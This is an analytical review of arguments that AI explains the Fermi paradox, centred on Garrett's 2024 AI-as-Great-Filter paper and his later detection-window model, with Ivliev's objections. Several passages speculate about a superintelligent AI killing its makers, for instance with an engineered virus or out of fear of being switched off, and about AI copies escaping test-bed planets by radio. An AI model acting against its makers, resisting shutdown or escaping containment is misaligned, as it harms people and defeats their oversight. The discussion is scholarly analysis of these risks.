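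The objection also doesn't show that AI is safe for the few civilisations that develop it. A commenter on *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* asked whether an AI that had destroyed its makers would be any more likely to expand than a civilisation that had avoided destruction. If both expand equally often, an empty sky is evidence that few civilisations develop AI, but not evidence about what AI does to those that do.

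### AI that dies, stays at home or hides

The objection does not apply to an AI that perishes with its makers. Garrett describes a case in which states build AI into their weapons and it sets off a nuclear war before it becomes superintelligent. It would still depend on human power stations and factories, so it could not carry on alone. AI is then a new trigger for nuclear war, and such a war has to meet the standard Hanson set for nuclear war in general, which is that it follows very reliably from situations like ours. A commenter on Armstrong's post had considered AI-powered weapons as the filter and found them a little unlikely, because civilisations would develop technologies in different orders. Some would presumably reach self-sufficient AI before they built the fatal weapon.

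Another possibility is an AI that wants nothing outside its own solar system. One argument for this in the same comment thread is that accidents are most likely to come from prototypes and weapons, and their makers would probably give them local goals, if only to limit the damage. Someone objected that almost any goal creates a demand for energy. The reply was that energy from another star would arrive far too late to help with a local goal. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) suggests, very tentatively, that super-AIs with ample resources and hardly any deaths might not multiply much either.

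These accounts reasonably explain how one AI might stay put, but they are hard to reconcile with the usual explanation of why it would kill its makers. In Bailey's account, it kills them because resources are useful for any goal, which is equally a reason to seek more elsewhere. An AI that stays put would need another motive for killing them, such as fear that they would switch it off.

Naudé takes a motive for hiding from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*. No civilisation can be sure of another's intentions, and any of them might suddenly leap ahead in technology, so each keeps quiet and destroys whoever it finds. In Naudé's supporting game, the attacker gains by removing a possible threat, and every outcome without an attack is worth zero to both sides. These payoffs make attacking the best choice, but they omit the risk, which Naudé mentions in the text, that an attack would reveal the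 attacker's position. Hiding would also limit an AI's growth, because using most of its star's light would produce detectable heat.

De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, proposed that AI is everywhere and takes no interest in us. In the simulations, which are based on the Drake equation, AI dominates the Milky Way in most runs and the universe in virtually all. Such an AI would probably see an unrelated biological species as neither a threat nor a resource, and would ignore it or study it. De Visscher calls this part of the work speculative at best. Indifference might explain why nobody has contacted us, but it does not explain why we see no sign of AI, since an AI with no interest in us would have no reason to hide its works.

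Speed alone could hide an expansion. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* pointed out that settlers moving at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light would cross the Galaxy only about 100 years behind the first light of their departure. Hardly any young civilisation would be looking during that interval. For settlers coming from a billion light years away, however, the interval would be a million years. Another commenter objected that if such expansions were common, most civilisations with an empty sky would have arisen early, before settlers had taken the available planets. But humanity arose on a planet billions of years younger than many others. The speed argument also gives AI no special role as a killer, because civilisations that survived could expand just as fast.

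In June 2026 Hanson and Anders Sandberg restated the expansion objection in an exchange on X. In the same exchange, the researcher Gavin Leech put made-up odds on the ways AI might leave a civilisation silent, totalling 27 per cent. He then noted that this figure is for one civilisation, while the silence requires every civilisation to be silent. For ten independent civilisations, the chance is 0.27^10, or about two in a million. For a million civilisations to have an even chance of all staying silent, each would need a 99.99993 per cent chance of doing so.

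The multiplication is right only if the outcomes are independent. Suppose the 27 per cent instead reflected our uncertainty about a general rule, for instance that every sufficiently capable AI loses interest in expanding. The same answer would then apply to every civilisation, and the chance would stay at 27 per cent however many there were. To explain the silence, AI proposals therefore need a reason that applies to all AIs.

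### Popov, Ivliev and whether rational machines would expand

In May 2026, Sergey Popov proposed in a Russian science newspaper a reason why an AI might not settle the Galaxy. A month later, Ivliev (2026) summarised and disputed his argument in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. By Ivliev's account, Popov expects civilisations to hand their most complex decisions to AI as those decisions become too hard for their members. If the main motives for settling the Galaxy are prestige and romance, a rational AI would see no point in it. On this view, civilisations stay where they are and need not die out.

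Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, agrees about prestige but thinks that rational machines would still have good reasons to send something. What is rational depends on one's goals, and a civilisation that wants to survive, keep its knowledge or study other living worlds has a use for copies of itself around other stars. Ivliev puts the condition as

pV > c

where p is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would end a civilisation confined to one place, V is the value it sets on its own survival, and c is the cost of sending backups.

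Sending probes to other stars could take little energy. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light has 4.5 × 10^13 joules of kinetic energy, roughly the energy of the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. This leaves out losses and the energy needed to slow down. Ivliev counts about 10,000 star systems within 100 light years, so one launch a year for 10,000 years would be enough to send a probe to each.

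The inequality assumes that the backups are harmless. Sagan and Newman had warned that self-copying probes could spread through the Galaxy like an infection, and an AI might also fear that distant copies of itself would become rivals. Ivliev replies that a careful AI could limit the copying or send probes that do not copy themselves. The larger difficulty for Popov's rule is that it has to hold for practically every civilisation, because Ivliev needs only one old civilisation to break it.

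The backups Ivliev describes would be small, use little power and avoid disturbing living worlds, so the absence of huge structures around stars is not evidence against them. Looking for small artefacts on the Moon or on asteroids would be a better test, but few searches have done this. If AIs expand in this way, step 3 of the expansion objection is weaker. Ivliev still thinks the simplest conclusion is that no such machines ever came here, because otherwise all of them must have stayed below our detection limits.

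Ivliev therefore places the filter before AI-run industry can maintain itself and expand away from its home planet, and roughly guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from that stage. AI could still be the filter, but only if it stops civilisations while its machines still depend on the planet they would ruin.

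## Garrett's argument from 2024 to 2026

Michael Garrett holds the Sir Bernard Lovell Chair of Astrophysics at the University of Manchester. He ran ASTRON, the Dutch institute for radio astronomy, from 2007 to 2016, and chairs the SETI committee of the International Academy of Astronautics, according to the Royal Society's *Professor Mike Garrett FRS*. He published his argument about AI in *Acta Astronautica* in June 2024. Since then he has moved to a different explanation of the silence, which uses the same arithmetic but does not require any civilisation to die.

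### The 2024 argument

Garrett reasons as follows:

1. Other technical civilisations arise in the Galaxy, and each develops AI, and later ASI, early in its technical history.
2. AI then destroys almost all of them, through war or through an ASI that disposes of its makers.
3. Settling other planets would protect a civilisation, but it takes longer than building ASI.
4. Almost every civilisation therefore ends while it is still confined to one planet, and L is about 100 to 200 years.

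The war could come before AI is superintelligent. Rival groups would build AI into their weapons, and because machines decide so quickly, a conflict could escalate far beyond anyone's intentions. A nuclear war would destroy both the machines and their makers. An ASI, by contrast, would probably not need its makers and might see their demand for energy and space as a nuisance. It might get rid of them, for instance by releasing an engineered virus. Garrett doubts that merging people with machines would save them, since an ASI would gain little from bodies that need constant maintenance and soon decline.

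The third step compares how quickly AI and space travel develop. ASI could arrive within a few decades, by some predictions, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades or even centuries. AI is mainly a problem of computation and can help to improve itself, whereas space travel has to overcome limits on energy and materials and a hostile environment. Garrett expects every civilisation to develop ASI before it can build a self-sustaining settlement on another planet.

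To find N, he takes 0.1 as the product of the first three factors in the Drake equation, which cover stars and planets. For the next three, which cover life, intelligence and technology, he uses another 0.1, a figure he describes as highly optimistic. This gives

N = 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 × L

so an L of 100 to 200 years makes N about 1 to 2. If civilisations arise independently, an average of one leaves a 37 per cent chance that the Galaxy now holds nobody but us, and an average of two leaves 14 per cent.

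Garrett thinks current searches would probably miss so few transmitters. Radio leakage like Earth's would be hard to detect even from a nearby star. Powerful directed signals, such as military radar, carry much further, but large radio telescopes cover only a small patch of sky at a time. Finding one or two transmitters in the whole Galaxy would take an instrument that monitors most of the sky at once.

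### Where the 100 to 200 years come from

Garrett inferred L from the order in which he expects two technologies to arrive on Earth. In an article for The Conversation, he put the typical lifetime lower, at perhaps less than 100 years. That is roughly the time between 1960, when humanity could first send and receive interstellar signals, and 2040, an estimated date for ASI.

The 80-year interval runs from a historical date to a forecast one, and both dates come from Earth, whose civilisation still exists. If L is 100 to 200 years, counted from 1960, our civilisation would end between 2060 and 2160.

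The order of the two technologies does not fix L within that range either, because it only requires a civilisation to die before it can settle other planets. If settlement took 500 years, the same reasoning would allow L to be nearly 500 years and N to be nearly 5.

### How well the silence supports a short L

Garrett describes a short L as consistent with the failure of SETI searches, but a very long L would also be consistent with the failure of the radio searches. One radio search he cites, made with the Green Bank Telescope, covered 11,680 stars. With his values for the other factors, an L of 100 million years would give a million civilisations, or one for every 200,000 stars. The search would then have had about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Other stars in the telescope's field of view raise that chance, though a more distant transmitter would have to be stronger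 for us to detect it.

The silence is equally consistent with rare life. Garrett acknowledges that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude below his 0.1 for the middle three factors. If those factors multiply to one in ten million, and civilisations last ten million years, then

N = 0.1 × 0.0000001 × 10,000,000 = 0.1

If life or intelligence were rare enough, the Galaxy would usually be empty of civilisations even if each one lasted an extremely long time. So a nearly empty Galaxy is evidence of a short civilisation lifetime, L, only for someone who already believes that life and intelligence are common.

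That belief creates a difficulty. Garrett's factors imply one new civilisation per century, or about 100 million in ten billion years. If one in a million survived its AI, 100 would have had a chance to spread through the Galaxy. For at least an even chance that none survived, each civilisation's chance of survival would have to be no more than about one in 140 million. If only the past five billion years are counted, to allow time for intelligence to evolve, the limit rises to about one in 70 million.

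AI would thus have to meet Bostrom's second condition, almost universal disaster. Garrett expects this because the pace of technological change is unprecedented, so all civilisations will probably misjudge its effects. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), a response on a website about interstellar exploration, objects to the word "probable" as too steeped in our own outlook. A reader commented there that Garrett seems to assume his conclusion and then fit the evidence to it. This criticism is fair about L, because the first two steps already assume that almost every civilisation dies early.

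### The machines left behind

In the same paper, Garrett writes that a post-biological civilisation, one whose members are machines, would be especially well suited to space and could spread throughout the Galaxy. He notes that astronomers have found no civilisation using the energy of whole stars or galaxies, and takes this as support for a filter that stops civilisations within a few centuries. But according to the expansion objection, machines that outlived their makers could have built such a civilisation. The filter therefore has to stop the machines too, and in his conclusion Garrett refers to the demise of both the makers and their machines.

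Of Garrett's two causes of death, only nuclear war would also destroy the ASI. An ASI that killed its makers with a virus would survive them, and he does not explain what would then destroy it.

In The Conversation, Garrett described a war between autonomous AI systems to which nations had ceded power, and suggested that it might destroy the systems as well. For this to act as a Great Filter, the machines would have to destroy one another in almost every civilisation. A reader of Centauri Dreams asked what it would mean for the Galaxy, over very long periods, if just one ASI survived such a collapse. According to the main article there, 100 to 200 years might be the right lifetime for biological civilisations, but our searches should also detect the activities of a machine culture.

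Ivliev proposes a threshold one step later than Garrett's, self-sustaining industry in space. An ASI that had killed its makers would still have to learn to mine, build and repair there without supplies from home. Machines could fail at this stage, but for it to act as a Great Filter, something would have to make nearly all of them fail.

### Whether other planets would be safe

Garrett recommends two precautions, regulating AI and settling other planets. He is not hopeful about regulation, because countries have different priorities, some would bend the rules to gain an advantage, AI research is spread around the world, and the technology moves faster than the law. He calls regulation "very difficult, if not impossible to achieve", yet concludes that the survival of consciousness in the universe may depend on it.

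Settlements would spread the risk. If AI destroyed one, the others might survive and learn from the failure. Garrett also suggests using separate planets as test beds, where people could study advanced AI without endangering everyone.

This is good protection against a war fought on Earth and some protection against a virus, which would need a ship to carry it, but it is much weaker against an ASI. One reader of Centauri Dreams argued that if people could reach a space colony, superintelligent AIs would get there first, since machines can withstand far greater acceleration. Software could also travel by radio, without a ship. A signal takes 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, where settlers would depend on computers for air and water. A test-bed planet would protect the others only if no copy of the AI could leave it by ship or radio.

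AI may in any case reach space first. Ivliev reports that in June 2026 SpaceX unveiled a satellite designed as an orbital data centre for AI, ahead of an application to launch up to a million of them. Ivliev treats such plans as commercial ambitions that may fail on engineering grounds. If they succeed, AI will have its own hardware and solar power in orbit long before any settlement can support itself.

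Timing is also a problem. If ASI always comes before settlement, a space programme can help only if it speeds up enormously or if regulation delays AI long enough. Any civilisation that saw the danger would presumably think of both precautions, so by Shulman's argument, the failure of these precautions elsewhere would be a bad sign for us.

In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), the space engineer Alex Ellery agrees that a competing ASI would make space technology urgent. Ellery proposes speeding up settlement with machines that build copies of themselves from local materials, so that industry in space could grow exponentially. These machines would need capable AI of their own, which Ellery would restrict to prevent harm. Ellery doubts that language models will lead to ASI, because they do not sense and act in the physical world, but thinks that systems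 combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning might. This doubt does not affect Garrett's argument, which does not depend on any particular route to ASI.

Ellery also suggests that another civilisation's self-copying probes may have visited the solar system, and proposes searching the Moon for unusual isotope ratios left by their nuclear reactors. A confirmed find would show that at least one civilisation, or its machines, had got past Garrett's filter.

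### The detection window

Garrett's later explanation develops an idea of Sagan's. In *On the Detectivity of Advanced Galactic Civilizations* (1973), Sagan argued that civilisations far enough ahead of us would use technologies and laws of nature we don't yet know, and would probably have little interest in talking to us. If this "communication horizon" lies about 1,000 years ahead of us, only about one technical civilisation in 10,000 is within our reach, and the nearest is some 10,000 light years away. The fraction is consistent with Sagan's earlier guess that civilisations last ten million years on average, since 1,000 years is one ten-thousandth of that.

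Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, a paper released that September and also published in *Acta Astronautica*, replaced the fixed horizon with one that depends on the speed of technological progress. The model assumes that a civilisation's technology grows exponentially:

K(t) = K₀ × e^(αt)

K(t) is the level of technology at time t, K₀ is the level at the start, and α is the growth rate per year. We can detect the civilisation only while K lies between two limits. Below Kmin its signals are too weak, and above Kmax it uses technologies that we cannot recognise. It reaches Kmin at time t₁ = ln(Kmin/K₀)/α and Kmax at time t₂ = ln(Kmax/K₀)/α. Subtracting the first from the second gives the detection window, τd:

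τd = ln(Kmax/Kmin)/α

The starting level of technology cancels out. The growth rate α equals ln 2, or about 0.69, divided by the time technology takes to double. Garrett assumes that a technology improves a millionfold between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete, and the natural logarithm of a million is about 14. With a doubling time of five years, α is 0.14 per year and the window is 14/0.14, or 100 years. Equivalently, a millionfold improvement takes about 20 doublings of five years each.

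| Doubling time | α per year | Detection window | Detectable civilisations, at one new civilisation per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.007 | 2,000 years | 20 |
| 25 years | 0.03 | 500 years | 5 |
| 5 years | 0.14 | 100 years | 1 |
| 1 year | 0.7 | 20 years | 0.2 |

Garrett associates the first three rows with pre-industrial societies, the later twentieth century and AI-driven progress, respectively. The last row represents a post-biological civilisation that keeps improving itself. Sagan's 1,000 years would correspond to a doubling time of 50 years. In Universe Today's *Alien Civilizations May Only Be Detectable For A Cosmic Blink*, the astrophysicist Brian Koberlein explains the result as Sagan's horizon shrinking to perhaps a decade or two.

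The size of the improvement matters little, since raising it from a million to 10^15 would lengthen the five-year case only to 250 years. The doubling time has a much larger effect, and the evidence for it is thin. Garrett relies on the designer Buckminster Fuller's estimate that human knowledge doubled about every 100 years until 1900 and every 25 years by 1950, and on the recent growth of computing power and AI. None of these measures how visible a civilisation is from another star.

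He also points out that within 50 years the sources of Earth's radio emissions have changed from a few powerful broadcasting antennas to billions of weak mobile devices. This supports the idea that any one kind of signal is detectable for only a short time. But he cites simulations in which an advanced civilisation could still detect the combined leakage from mobile networks and radar.

Variation between civilisations would lengthen the average window, just as it lengthens L. Suppose nine civilisations in ten double their technology every five years and the tenth does so every 100 years. The average window is then 290 years, and the slow tenth makes up about 70 per cent of the civilisations we could detect. Garrett recognises that searches would favour slow growers. He also allows that some civilisations might leave automatic beacons running, but thinks we might have expected to find them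 by now. If one civilisation in 100 left a beacon that lasted 10,000 years, these beacons would add 100 years to the average window.

### The same sum with a different meaning

Garrett replaces L with τd and leaves the other factors unchanged, so a window of 100 to 200 years still gives an N of 1 to 2. N is now the number of civilisations we could detect, rather than the number of communicating civilisations alive in the Galaxy at one time, as it was in 2024. The Galaxy may therefore hold many more. If each lasted ten million years, 100,000 would exist today, and one or two of them would be in the window.

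So many old civilisations would make the absence of settlers harder to explain, because each would have had time to cross the Galaxy. The window also does not apply to everything they might build. Garrett advises astronomers to look for waste heat and very large structures, which he expects to remain detectable for millions of years whatever technology produced them. Ellery notes that several infrared searches for shells of solar collectors around stars have found none. The window can explain why we hear no familiar radio signals, but Garrett needs a further assumption to explain the lack of large structures. His suggestion that the most advanced societies may choose to leave few traces could fill this gap, but it would have to hold for nearly all of them.

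In *Blink and you'll miss it*, Garrett does not withdraw his 2024 thesis, but he cites it only to support the point that people may fail to control AI. He adds that a post-biological civilisation might then go on evolving and expanding without them. He calls this new explanation a "transcendence filter" and contrasts it with both rarity and self-destruction. AI is still a danger to its makers, and he ends by wondering whether human intelligence will still be around to see what SETI finds. But the machines now survive, which removes the tension in the 2024 paper. It also means that the silence is no longer evidence about the danger of AI, since a civilisation would disappear from view in the same way whether its makers had prospered or died.

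Both explanations could be partly true, with some civilisations destroying themselves and others becoming undetectable. But they cannot both account for most of the silence, because if almost every civilisation dies within 200 years, along with its machines, few survive to become undetectable.

Garrett's recent statements favour the later explanation. In The EXPERT's *Science or just fiction* (2026), a University of Manchester interview published in March, he said it would be arrogant to think that our "stone age technology" could detect something 10,000 years more advanced. The interviewer calls this his favourite theory. In July, Garrett (2026) restated the model in a four-page paper for an International Astronomical Union symposium and argued that the detection window is more relevant to SETI than L.
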